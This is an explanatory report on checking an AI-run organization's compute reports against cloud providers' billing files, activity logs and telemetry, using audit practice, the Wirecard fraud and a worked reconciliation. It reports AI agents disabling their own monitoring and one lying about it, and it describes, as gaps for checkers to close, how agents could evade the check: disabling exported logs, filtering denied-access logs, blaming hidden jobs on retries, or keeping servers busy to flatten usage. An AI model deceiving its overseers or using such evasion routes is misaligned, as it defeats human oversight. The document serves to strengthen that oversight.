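# Cloud and compute providers' records as a check on what an AI-run organization reports

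## Why an outside record of computing use is wanted, and what makes a bank statement good evidence

Compute providers rent out computing hardware. They include large cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. They measure what each customer uses in order to bill customers and manage their machines. Anyone who doubts a customer's account of its own computing could therefore check it against the provider's figures, as an auditor checks a company's cash book against its bank statement.

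This kind of check is especially useful for an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, agency or unit in which AI systems do most of the work and write most of the reports, under human owners or overseers. For example, a research firm might have three human directors and several thousand AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each month, an agent compiles a report for the directors from the firm's internal logs, showing how much computing the firm used and on which projects. Other agents maintain the servers that hold those logs, and some of them can edit or delete entries. A director who doubts the report can open the logs, but the AI systems that wrote the report also control the logs.

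Ordinary firms guard against fraud by dividing the work. One employee orders equipment, another pays for it and a third keeps the books, so a fraud usually needs two people to agree. An AI-run organization can divide the work too, but if all its agents run on the same model, a flaw that leads one to misreport may well be present in the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two internal incidents in which AI agents weakened the monitoring that people had set over them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Both incidents involved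 safety monitoring rather than records of computing use, but an agent with the right permissions can also switch off a usage log, and it can do so without planning to deceive anyone.

Self-reports are a doubtful basis for oversight even when people write them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that governments often learn about advanced AI development from the developers themselves, who have growing incentives to obscure it.

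### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" means computing work, or the capacity to do it. Most AI computing runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations that AI models need. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Advanced models run in data centers that house tens of thousands of these chips.

Two units matter for checking a report. A GPU-hour is one accelerator made available to a customer for one hour, and it is the usual unit for billing. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a total in FLOP expresses how much calculation actually took place. The two are linked by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization, the share of that peak which a job achieves:

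FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Suppose an organization rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and the jobs reach 40 percent of this, the total is about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 percent utilization, the same number of GPU-hours would produce half that total. A checker who knows the GPU-hours but not the utilization can still set a ceiling of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what the chips would have performed at full utilization.

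A ceiling of this kind reveals a good deal about an organization made of AI systems, because an AI system acts only while a chip is calculating. Every message it writes and every step it plans uses compute, so the organization cannot expand its activity very far without using more. Human employees, by contrast, can plan a project or keep a second set of books without any meter registering it. Heim and colleagues consider compute a better point of control than the other inputs to AI development, partly because people can detect and count physical hardware and can deny others access to it.

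However, compute use is only a rough measure of how much an organization does. A smaller model or better software can do the same work with fewer operations, and an organization may pay for reserved capacity it doesn't use. Compute use alone also gives little evidence of what the organization was doing.

### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long had to audit clients who control their own books. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies, and two of its standards deal with this problem.

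The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and questioning the company's staff is not enough on its own. So if an auditor doubts an AI-run organization's internal log because of who can edit it, a million more lines of the log would add little, as would an interview with the agents that keep it.

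A bank's figures do well in this ranking because the bank keeps its ledger for its own business and the client can access it only through transactions. The bank also owes the client the balance, so if it overstates the balance, it may have to pay the difference.

PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets out how auditors get evidence from a bank, a procedure called confirmation. The auditor chooses which balances to check, writes to the bank, and receives the answer directly from it. If the bank sends its reply to the client by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again. A reply that is unsigned or comes from an unexpected address may point to tampering. The auditor can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which may give better evidence than asking the bank to agree to a figure, though fewer recipients answer. For cash held by a third party, the standard requires either confirmation or direct access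 to the third party's information. It allows auditors to use indirect evidence for customers' unpaid bills where experience shows that confirmation is not feasible, but it makes no such allowance for cash.

### Five tests for an outside record

These rules yield five tests that apply to a record of computing as well as to a record of money.

1. *Another party made the record.* That party also has to know the facts and have no strong reason to favor the client. The board tells auditors to take into account anything they learn about a confirming party's bias or incentives.

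2. *It was made at the time of the event.* Neither standard contains this test in so many words; the preference for original documents comes nearest. A bank enters a payment when the payment happens, before anyone knows which payments an auditor will later ask about. A letter composed two years afterwards is only as good as the entries behind it.

3. *The client cannot alter it.* This has to hold for the original and for whatever copy the checker reads.

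4. *It reaches the checker directly.* The auditor sends the request and receives the reply. If an intermediary carries the messages and the client has the power to override the intermediary's controls, the board forbids its use.

5. *It covers every account.* A perfect statement for one account is no evidence about another.

A cloud invoice can pass some of these tests and fail others. The provider wrote it, soon after the usage it lists. But if the customer downloads it as a PDF and forwards it to the checker, the file has passed through the customer's systems. A PCAOB rule covers this situation for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors must find out how the company received and stored the file, then test either the file for changes or the company's controls over it. The PCAOB staff guidance includes a worked example about vendors' PDF invoices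 that a company uploads to its own repository. If the agents in an AI-run organization run that repository, testing the controls means testing the systems under suspicion, so it is simpler to get the invoice from the provider.

Covering every account is the hardest test to meet, and bank confirmation is weak here too. Auditors distinguish between existence, which is whether the items in the books are real, and completeness, which is whether every real item is in the books. A company that wants to look rich invents cash, so the auditor starts from the client's list of accounts and asks the banks whether the money exists. An AI-run organization with something to hide would more likely report too little compute than too much. This is closer to hiding debt, and the client's own list is a poor place to start looking for hidden debt because the debt is missing from it.

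The PCAOB standard offers two partial remedies. Auditors should choose which cash balances to check based on how the company manages its money, and they should consider asking a bank about its other dealings with the client, such as credit lines and guarantees. Neither step would reveal a bank that the client never mentioned and that left no trace in the client's dealings. The equivalent gap for compute could be an undisclosed account at a second provider or undisclosed hardware that the organization owns.

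### Wirecard and the false confirmation

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), could find no proof of about $2.1 billion that the company claimed to hold in Asian banks. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020) recounts a Financial Times report that the auditors had relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly held the money at a Singapore bank from 2016 to 2018. The bank later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there. Wirecard claimed in 2019 that the balances had moved to the Philippines. In DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*, the governor of the Philippine central bank said that the documents were fake and that the two banks named had denied that Wirecard was a client.

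According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), the director of the trustee company issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018 falsely stating that it held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and a second man to six and a half years for instigating five of the letters. Both said they would appeal. The main criminal trial, in Munich, has been running since December 2022, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the verdict date.

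The letters show that evidence can come from an outside party and still be unreliable. The trustee was a separate company in another country, and it addressed its letters to the auditors as well as to Wirecard. But no bank ledger supported the letters, and the court found that the director wrote them to keep up a business relationship with Wirecard's executives and the second man. Asking the Singapore bank directly would probably have exposed the gap years earlier. The equivalent mistake in computing would be to accept a certificate from a reseller or consultant when one could ask the company that operates the machines.

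An auditor can choose the right institution to ask and still send the request to the wrong address. Kahn's article also covers Parmalat, an Italian food company that failed in 2003 over a fictitious $9 billion. Parmalat had given its auditors an address for the confirmation request that belonged to one of its own lawyers. Brian Fox, whose company Confirmation runs an electronic network between auditors and banks, told Kahn that auditors too often use the contact details that the client supplies. Fox has a commercial interest in saying so, but his network did lead to the discovery of a $215 million fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, an American commodities broker. An owner who asks an AI-run organization for its contact at the cloud company, and writes to that address, would repeat the Parmalat auditors' mistake.

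### The provider as record keeper

Heim and colleagues made the fullest early case for giving compute providers a part in the oversight of AI. They propose four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects customers' models and data with physical and digital defenses | Preventing the theft of a trained model |
| Record keeping | Collects and maintains high-level information on how customers use its infrastructure | Tracing an incident to a customer afterwards |
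| Verifying | Actively checks customers' identities, certain activities and broad properties of their AI systems | Confirming that a developer reported a training run above a legal threshold |
| Enforcing | Restricts or refuses computing to customers who break the rules | Declining to run an unlicensed model |

Record keeping is the role that resembles a bank statement, and it requires the least from the provider. Heim and colleagues call providers "inherently record keepers" because they already store technical data to bill customers, manage resources and track whether they delivered the promised service. These records, which range from invoices to hardware measurements, exist whether or not anyone outside asks for them. Heim and colleagues treat the duty to report to a government separately, and argue that in many cases the provider should disclose the information only when a legal authority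 requires it.

Comparisons between clouds and banks usually concern "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require a bank to establish whom it is dealing with. Interconnected, a technology blog, made that comparison in 2023, when the White House was preparing an executive order on AI, and Heim and colleagues draw on it too. Identity checks don't make a bank's records of transactions reliable, since a bank could hold flawless identity papers and still keep a careless ledger. But they help make the records complete, because a provider that does not know who is behind its customers cannot tell which accounts belong to one organization.

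*Governing Through the Cloud* is about AI developers and their regulators, and its proposals cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Part of its argument does not carry over when the idea is extended to AI-run organizations. Heim and colleagues expect the rules to place only a modest burden on privacy and competition because they would apply to just a few large companies, with workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. An AI-run organization might rent a few dozen chips, and there could be many such organizations. The person who wants the record may also be an owner or auditor with no regulatory powers.

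The extension also requires more exact figures, because an owner checking whether a report left something out could miss an undeclared project small enough to fall within the margin of error. A regulator checking whether a training run crossed a legal threshold can tolerate an error of 30 percent if the run was far from it.

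## What providers record, and who can change it

The precision of a check depends on which of the provider's records the checker obtains. Renting out a single machine creates records in several separate systems, and the customer has much more control over some than others. Billing records are the provider's list of what it supplied and charged for. Activity logs are time-stamped lists of actions in a cloud account, such as starting a machine or changing a permission. Telemetry consists of measurements of running hardware, such as power draw, chip activity and network traffic.

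### One server, from request to invoice

Suppose an agent at a research firm rents a server with eight accelerators for $24 an hour, from 9:00 on 3 March to 9:00 on 10 March.

The agent sends a command to the provider's control system, using a credential issued by the firm. The system checks that the credential carries the right permission and writes an entry in the activity log. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, an entry holds the identity behind the command and, in most cases, the internet address it came from. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* states that entries in Azure, its cloud, usually become available within 3 to 20 minutes. The log identifies only the credential, so if ten agents share one, or an agent uses a director's, the entry does not show which of them acted.

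Scheduling software then picks a physical machine with eight free accelerators and assigns it to the firm's account. The provider keeps a record of this allocation internally, and customers seldom see more of it than an identifier. The record can still help a checker because it ties the customer to particular hardware in a particular building. How long it is kept depends on the provider. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically keep different records for different lengths of time, depending on how sensitive the records are and on business or legal needs.

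A meter counts the time the server runs. Seven days come to 168 hours, or 1,344 GPU-hours for the eight accelerators, even if the server computes nothing. The provider's monitoring equipment also collects telemetry during the week, mainly to spot faults.

The command that returns the server produces another log entry and stops the meter. Some machines start and stop without such a command, because customers can set rules that add machines when demand rises and remove them when it falls. Google Cloud records these automatic changes in a separate System Event log.

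Billing software then multiplies the hours by the customer's price, which gives $4,032. Rounding can occur at this step. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, warns in *Usage data conformance with FOCUS* that its consumption figure includes minimum billing increments and can therefore overstate the running time of short jobs.

The charge remains provisional until the provider closes the billing period, usually a calendar month, and issues an invoice. It can change even after that. The FinOps Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that maintains a common format for billing data, gives a case in its *Examples*. A provider invoices May's usage on 8 June and discovers on 5 July that it left out a charge. It adds the charge to a later period that is still open, marks the row as a correction and keeps the May dates on it.

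The format allows a provider to deliver a correction in three ways. It can overwrite the old file, which erases the earlier figures unless someone has saved them. It can keep the old rows and add new ones that raise or lower the totals. Or it can cancel each wrong row with an equal and opposite one and then enter the right figure, which preserves the whole history. The format permits overwriting even for a closed month if the invoice total stays the same, for example when the provider moves a cost from one server to another. A checker who wants to know which server did the work therefore needs a dated copy saved when the month closes.

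Providers generally keep billing records longer than the other two groups. They need these records for their own accounts, and Heim and colleagues list financial record keeping among the legal duties that make providers keep customer data. The required period varies by country but is usually several years.

### How far a customer can falsify each kind of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers could use for oversight into five categories. They assessed whether providers already collect each category and how a customer might falsify it. They drew on conversations with companies and on the privacy policies of six providers, from AWS to the small GPU cloud FluidStack.

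Heim and colleagues rated customer information the least secure of the data that providers already hold. Names, billing addresses and internet addresses come from the customer, who can fake many of them. The technical part of the billing data rated best, with the hardware configuration and the hours of use judged "highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter". The provider owns both the machine and the meter, so a customer who wanted 168 hours to appear as 100 would have to break into the billing system or get help from someone inside the provider.

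Telemetry falls in between, and Heim and colleagues divide it into two kinds. Providers already collect measurements for whole clusters, such as power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some also collect measurements from individual machines, such as how busy the accelerator's cores and memory are. A customer cannot easily edit the readings but can change what produces them, for instance by running pointless calculations to make an idle chip look busy. Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to slow the real work.

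How hard a reading is to tamper with also depends on where the provider takes it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power. Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, not to resist tampering, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. A power meter on the rack is harder to tamper with because the customer's software cannot reach it.

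The last category is a job's code, training data and settings. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot keep or inspect this material. A provider can therefore confirm that the firm had eight accelerators for a week, but it has no copy of the program that ran on them.

These assessments are expert judgments, and neither work reports an attempt to deceive a working billing system. They apply to the figures in a bill, but not to all of its text. Many providers let customers tag their machines, and the tags appear in the billing data. If an agent tags a server "safety testing", the provider's file will contain that phrase, but it is still the agent's claim.

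Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware on a scale from "speculative" to "currently deployable", and gives billing records and related metadata the top rating. Ansari relies largely on Heim and colleagues for this rating, so it adds little independent support. The paper is more useful on the main limitation, which is that each provider's data covers only its own services and no one adds up the totals across providers. Billing data is therefore strong evidence that the listed hours were real, but weak evidence that the list is complete.

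### Which logs an administrator can switch off

A billing record can show that eight accelerators ran for a week. A checker needs the activity log to learn which credential started them, or whether anyone changed the permissions the day before. In an AI-run organization, some agents may hold administrator rights, which let them change nearly any setting in the cloud account. The log is a useful check on those agents only if their rights do not extend to the log.

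AWS logs account activity in a service called CloudTrail. Every account has an event history, which is on by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes it as an immutable record of the past 90 days of "management events", which include creating, modifying and deleting resources such as servers and user accounts.

AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains that the customer must set up its own store to keep events for more than 90 days. One option is a "trail", which copies events into storage the customer controls. AWS's *ACCT.07 Deliver CloudTrail logs to a protected S3 bucket* shows that whoever creates a trail chooses which events it copies and can leave out, for example, those from the encryption-key service. An administrator can later change or delete the trail. Doing so does not affect the event history, and the customer cannot exclude encryption-key events from that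 history.

Google Cloud similarly always writes Admin Activity logs, which record changes such as creating a machine or altering permissions, and System Event logs. Customers cannot disable or filter either type, and Google Cloud keeps generating them even if a customer turns off the logging service's programming interface. Google Cloud stores both in an area called "_Required". An administrator can send copies elsewhere, but the originals stay there. According to a setup guide from Inventive HQ, the retention period is fixed at 400 days.

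Customers have more control over Google Cloud's other logs. Data Access logs, which record who read or changed the customer's data, are off by default for every service except the BigQuery database, partly because of their size. Policy Denied logs record attempts that Google Cloud blocked for violating a security policy. A customer cannot stop Google Cloud from generating these logs, but an administrator can filter them out of storage. An agent that probed for forbidden permissions could in principle hide its failed attempts this way.

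Azure generates an activity log by default, and customers cannot change or delete its entries. Microsoft deletes them after 90 days. The log leaves out most read operations. Azure's resource logs, which cover actions inside a resource, such as a request to a database, do not exist until the customer sets them up.

All three companies record management actions whether or not the customer wants them to, but leave it mostly to the customer to record what happens to data inside the account. Only the records the companies always keep are like a bank's own ledger. A log in the customer's own storage is more like a cash book the customer has copied from bank statements. It may be accurate, but the customer could have changed it.

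The management record has gaps. A single AWS search covers one account and one geographical region, so a checker who looks only at the region where the firm usually works would miss a server started in another. The log also records the start of a server but not the jobs that run on it. An agent could rent 1,000 servers in January and use the firm's own scheduling software to divide them among projects all year. The provider's activity log might then show little beyond the rental, while the history of the jobs would be in files that the agents control.

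AWS's and Azure's built-in logs keep entries for only 90 days, so an annual audit that relied on them would find about three-quarters of the year missing. Even quarterly audits would miss two days in July to September and two in October to December, since each of those quarters lasts 92 days. Once a server has been running for more than 90 days, the log no longer shows its creation, although the bills continue. Microsoft notes that Azure records who created a resource only in the activity log.

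Owners can remedy this by continuously exporting the log to an account that they control and the agents cannot administer. Azure customers can keep exported entries for up to 12 years. Owners can also check the export against the built-in history, provided they do so within 90 days. The built-in history offers some protection if an agent cuts off the export. On AWS, stopping a trail is a management action, so it should leave an entry in the event history that the agent cannot remove. The owners would have to look for that entry before it expires after 90 days.

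### The common format for billing data

A checker whose client rents from several providers has to combine the providers' usage files. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) gives those files the same columns and definitions. (FinOps is the practice of managing cloud spending.) The project's steering committee ratified the current version, the FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification 1.4* (2026), on 4 June 2026. TechTarget reported that version 1.5 was set for December 2026.

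FOCUS 1.4 has four datasets. Cost and Usage lists individual charges, Invoice Detail lists invoice lines, Billing Period lists the periods the charges belong to, and Contract Commitment lists the terms of long-term deals. Invoice Detail and Billing Period are new. Alpay and Cowsert (2026) explain in *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* that finance staff could not always match invoice lines to the usage behind them. With the new datasets, a checker could start from a payment in the firm's bank account, find the invoice it settled, and trace that invoice to individual servers and hours.

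The following row, from the FinOps Foundation's *Examples* on long-term discounts, covers a single hour. A customer of an example provider, Aura Web, has paid $402,960 in advance for one server for a year.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ChargeCategory | Usage | The charge is for using something, not for buying a commitment |
| SkuId | AURAWEB-USEAST1-COMPUTE-USAGE | The product's code in the provider's catalog |
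| PricingCategory | Committed | The price comes from a long-term deal |
| PricingQuantity | 1 | Number of units that the provider priced |
| ConsumedQuantity | 1 | Hours of the server that the customer used |
| ListCost | $69.00 | What the hour would have cost at the public price |
| BilledCost | $0.00 | What the row adds to the invoice: nothing, because the customer has already paid |
| EffectiveCost | $46.00 | The hour's share of the advance payment ($402,960 ÷ 8,760 hours) |
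| CommitmentDiscountId | An identifier | Links the hour to the original purchase |
| CommitmentDiscountQuantity | 1 | Hours of the commitment that this hour used up |
| CommitmentDiscountStatus | Used | The customer made use of the commitment in this hour |

Other columns give the start and end of the period, and Microsoft's *FOCUS cost and usage details file schema* defines the start as inclusive and the end as exclusive, so adjoining hours do not overlap. FOCUS 1.4 also has separate columns for the service provider, the host provider and the company that issues the invoice. If the firm buys through a reseller, the checker can use these to identify the company that runs the machines. To find how much computing the firm rented, the checker adds up the consumed quantities for accelerator servers and multiplies by the number of accelerators in each. No column records how heavily the chips were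 used, which the checker would need to convert hours into FLOP.

Providers adopt new versions of FOCUS slowly. AWS made its version 1.2 export generally available only in December 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency* (2025). Nebius also exports version 1.2, but without support for tags or sub-accounts. So a checker in late 2026 may receive files without the datasets that connect usage to invoices, and have to ask the provider for that information separately.

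### Why a bill for reserved capacity is a flat line

The sample row adds nothing to the invoice. The $402,960 charge appears once, on the day of purchase, and each hour of use after that adds $0.00. The invoice is the same whether the customer runs the server all year or never turns it on, so a checker can't tell from it how much the server was used.

Paying by the month makes little difference, because the amount billed depends on the number of days in the month, not on use. In Microsoft's example, a commitment that costs $365 a year is billed at $31 on 1 January and $28 on 1 February. An AI-run organization that had reserved 1,000 accelerators could double its activity or stop work altogether without changing the bill.

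The detailed usage file is more informative because it separates used hours from unused ones. The FinOps Foundation's examples include a spending plan that the customer used for 18 hours of a day and wasted for six, and another that the customer never used, for which all 24 rows have the status "Unused". The Foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status* defines a FOCUS column that makes the same distinction for capacity reservations, where the provider holds hardware ready for a customer. Broadcom's *Capacity Reservation Usage Reporting* shows that AWS's own usage reports mark used hours with the term "Reservation" and unused hours with "UnusedBox".

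A row marked "Unused" is good evidence that the reserved server was not running in that hour, but "Used" shows only that a running server took up the reservation, and that server may have been idle. An organization that wanted to hide when it was busy could leave its servers on all the time. The usage file would then be as flat as the invoice, and only telemetry could distinguish the busy hours from the idle ones.

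Some providers' files lack even these labels. Nebius does not support the capacity-reservation feature of FOCUS, and its export does not list buying a commitment as a purchase. Nebius acknowledges that customers therefore cannot check whether the hourly costs add up to the commitment's original price. Specialist GPU clouds like Nebius are a natural choice for an AI-run organization, so a checker should find out what a provider's export contains before relying on it.

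### Bare metal and confidential computing

Bare-metal rental is one of two widely available services that further reduce what a provider can observe. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider runs a hypervisor, software that divides physical machines into virtual ones. In a bare-metal rental, the customer takes over the whole machine and installs its own operating system. The provider then has no software running underneath the customer's, so it loses a convenient place to measure how busy the machine is. It could ask the customer to install a monitoring program, but a customer with full control of the machine can stop the program or feed it false readings.

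The provider can still measure the power supplied to the rack and the traffic through its own network switches. It also still records which machine it handed over and for how long, so the billing data is as hard to falsify as before. However, customers often rent large bare-metal clusters for months at a fixed price, so the bill doesn't change with how much they use the machines.

Confidential computing protects the content of a job. The processor encrypts the data in the machine's memory and holds the keys, so the operator's software, including the hypervisor, cannot read the data. Customers can then rely on the hardware, rather than on a provider's promise not to look at their code and data, to keep out any operator that does not physically tamper with the machine. Confidential computing does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks, which chip makers exclude from its scope. In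 2025, researchers broke Intel's and AMD's versions with three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which used devices placed between the processor and the memory. The provider can still count the hours and measure power and the volume of traffic. It may lose some of the chip's internal readings, because detailed measurements can reveal something about the data, which gives chip makers a reason to block them. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more development, the same hardware could also help oversight by letting a customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest.

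An AI-run organization may have good reasons to use both services, such as speed or protecting its clients' data, so using them is not in itself a sign of concealment. But if it also reserves its capacity, the provider has little evidence of actual use beyond power and network measurements.

### The records compared

The retention periods for activity logs below apply to the built-in logs. "Provider's policy" means each provider sets its own period, within the law.

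| Record | Maker | Who can alter it | Retention | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Customer, who supplies them to the provider | Customer, by giving false details | Provider's policy | Who claims to hold the account |
| Allocation record | Provider | Provider | Provider's policy | Which physical machines the customer had |
| Detailed usage file, such as a FOCUS export | Provider; the customer writes any tags | Provider, through corrections; the customer can edit its own copy | Provider's policy and financial law, usually several years | Type of hardware, hours and cost |
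| Invoice | Provider | Provider, through corrections; the customer can edit its own copy | As for the usage file | What the customer owes; for reserved capacity, nothing about use |
| AWS event history | AWS | No one in the customer's account | 90 days | Management actions, for one account and region at a time |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity and System Event logs | Google Cloud | No one in the customer's account | 400 days | Changes to machines, settings and permissions, including automatic ones |
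| Azure activity log | Microsoft | No one in the customer's account | 90 days | Management actions, including who created a resource |
| Optional and exported logs | Provider's software, as the customer has set it up | Account administrators, who can switch them off or redirect them | Customer's choice | Access to data, and a longer history of management actions |
| Power and network telemetry | Provider | Provider; the customer can distort it by changing the workload | Provider's policy | Rough level of activity |
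| Telemetry from inside the machine | Some providers | Provider; the customer can distort it, most easily on bare metal | Provider's policy | How hard the chips worked |
| Code, training data and job settings | Customer | Customer | Customer's choice | What the job was; the provider typically has no copy |

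## Comparing the organization's report with the provider's record

The detailed usage file is the best provider record to compare with an organization's own report, because it lists the hours for each machine and the customer cannot change the provider's copy. The comparison is like a bank reconciliation, in which a bookkeeper matches the entries in the cash book with those on the bank's statement and then has to explain any unmatched entries.

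An imaginary AI-run research organization rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for the 30 days of June, a total of 14.4 million GPU-hours. Its agents write a report that accounts for 13.9 million: 7.0 million for training a new model, 4.9 million for running the agents themselves, 1.5 million for experiments and 0.5 million when chips were idle. One of the human directors asks the provider for its usage file and has someone outside the organization check the report against it.

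### Matching the hours

The checker should first compare GPU-hours, because the provider meters them directly and can only estimate FLOP. The organization's list and the provider's list need to cover the same accounts and the same 30 days.

The checker then compares the organization's report with the provider's record server by server and day by day, because errors in a monthly total can offset each other. If the report left out 500,000 hours of one job and counted 200,000 hours of another twice, the totals would differ by only 300,000 hours.

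In the example, the totals differ by 500,000 GPU-hours. The provider's outage log shows that hardware faults and network failures put chips out of service for 200,000 GPU-hours in June. The organization left these hours out of its report because it could not use the chips, while the provider's file includes them because the organization was still renting the chips. The checker can accept this explanation because the log lists the machines and times, and the provider has no reason to exaggerate outages for which it may owe a refund.

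| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Provider's usage file (20,000 chips × 720 hours) | 14,400,000 |
| Organization's report | 13,900,000 |
| Difference | 500,000 |
| Outages in the provider's log | 200,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 300,000 (2.1% of the rental) |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a related check to help enforce American export controls. The cloud company would add up all of each customer's jobs and compare the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. Both figures would come from the provider, so the check would test whether the provider's records agree with each other, not whether they match a report the customer wrote.

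### Innocent causes of a mismatch

An honest organization can easily produce a gap of this size. Four common causes are time zones, retries, shared accounts and credits.

| Cause | How it opens a gap | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Time zones | The provider's month runs on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the report's on US Pacific time, seven hours behind. The June report misses the first seven hours of the rental, or 140,000 GPU-hours. | Recalculate both lists in UTC from time-stamped rows. The missing hours should turn up in the May report. |
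| Retries | A training job crashes and repeats work from its last saved state, but the report counts only the successful attempt. Ten crashes that each cost three hours on 10,000 chips add up to 300,000 GPU-hours. | Match the crash times to the provider's fault records and to drops in power use or network traffic. |
| Shared accounts | A partner or another department runs jobs in the same cloud account. The provider's file covers both users and the report covers one. | Get the provider's list of sub-accounts and credentials, obtain the other user's report, and add the two reports together. |
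| Credits | The organization works out its hours from the money it paid. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a refund of $600,000 makes 300,000 GPU-hours disappear. | Use the quantities in the usage file instead of the costs, and trace each credit to the event behind it. |

Any of these could account for much of the remainder, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of dishonesty. But an agent could also use them to hide an undeclared job. For example, it could attribute the job's hours to retries, and the organization's crash log would support that claim because the agents maintain the log.

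An explanation is more convincing when it predicts which rows should differ. A time-zone error affects every machine for the same seven hours, but a crash affects only the machines on one job, starting at one moment. The checker should ask whether the rows that differ match the explanation in this way, and whether a record that the agents do not control supports it. The checker must also avoid counting the same event twice. If the provider issued a credit for the June outages, the checker has already deducted those hours.

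### What could run in 300,000 GPU-hours

Suppose none of these causes explains the last 300,000 GPU-hours. They are only 2.1 percent of the rental, but they equal 417 chips running all month, or about 52 servers with eight chips each. If each server can host 50 agent sessions at once, about 2,600 AI agents could have worked through June without appearing in the report. The figure of 50 is an assumption, and the real number depends heavily on model size and how fast the agents have to respond. At 10 sessions per server, the servers could still host about 520 agents.

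The hours may not have been spread evenly either. The whole cluster could have run an undeclared job for 15 hours, which is one reason to compare the lists day by day.

To compare the remainder with a training run, the checker has to convert its GPU-hours into FLOP, using the chip's peak speed and utilization. An H100 performs up to 989 × 10^12 operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. At 40 percent utilization, 300,000 GPU-hours come to about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

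An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another language model, with 1 billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 10^23 FLOP. The organization could therefore have used the unexplained hours to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model, or about four such image generators.

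These are small models by current standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, about 23 times the remainder. A regulator concerned only with that threshold could reasonably stop here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim of such a check: the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A director checking for unauthorized agents has a much lower threshold, and 417 chips are well above it.

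The checker should therefore set the tolerance for unexplained hours as an absolute number, based on what the checker wants to rule out. For an organization that rents 64 chips, 2.1 percent is little more than one chip. At the same assumed density, that chip could host about eight agents.

### Why a comparison in FLOP would miss the gap

If the checker had compared FLOP from the start, the 300,000 GPU-hours would probably have gone unnoticed. FLOP is estimated by multiplying the number of accelerators, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization. The provider's billing system supplies the first two. Peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet, but it depends on the number format, and 8-bit formats typically run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Utilization depends on the customer's software, and many providers do not measure it.

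Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of making the estimate. A "theoretical" estimate multiplies the peak capacity of the hardware the provider allocated by the rental time and an assumed utilization, so it needs little more than billing data. An "empirical" estimate uses measurements of the running machines, such as how busy the cores were or how much data passed through memory. It can be much more precise, but Heim and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for any particular job because some of the operations may belong to other work. When jobs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each job's utilization separately, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

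If the checker has to assume a utilization figure, the choice makes a large difference:

| Assumed utilization | FLOP for the whole rental | FLOP for the unexplained 300,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^23 |

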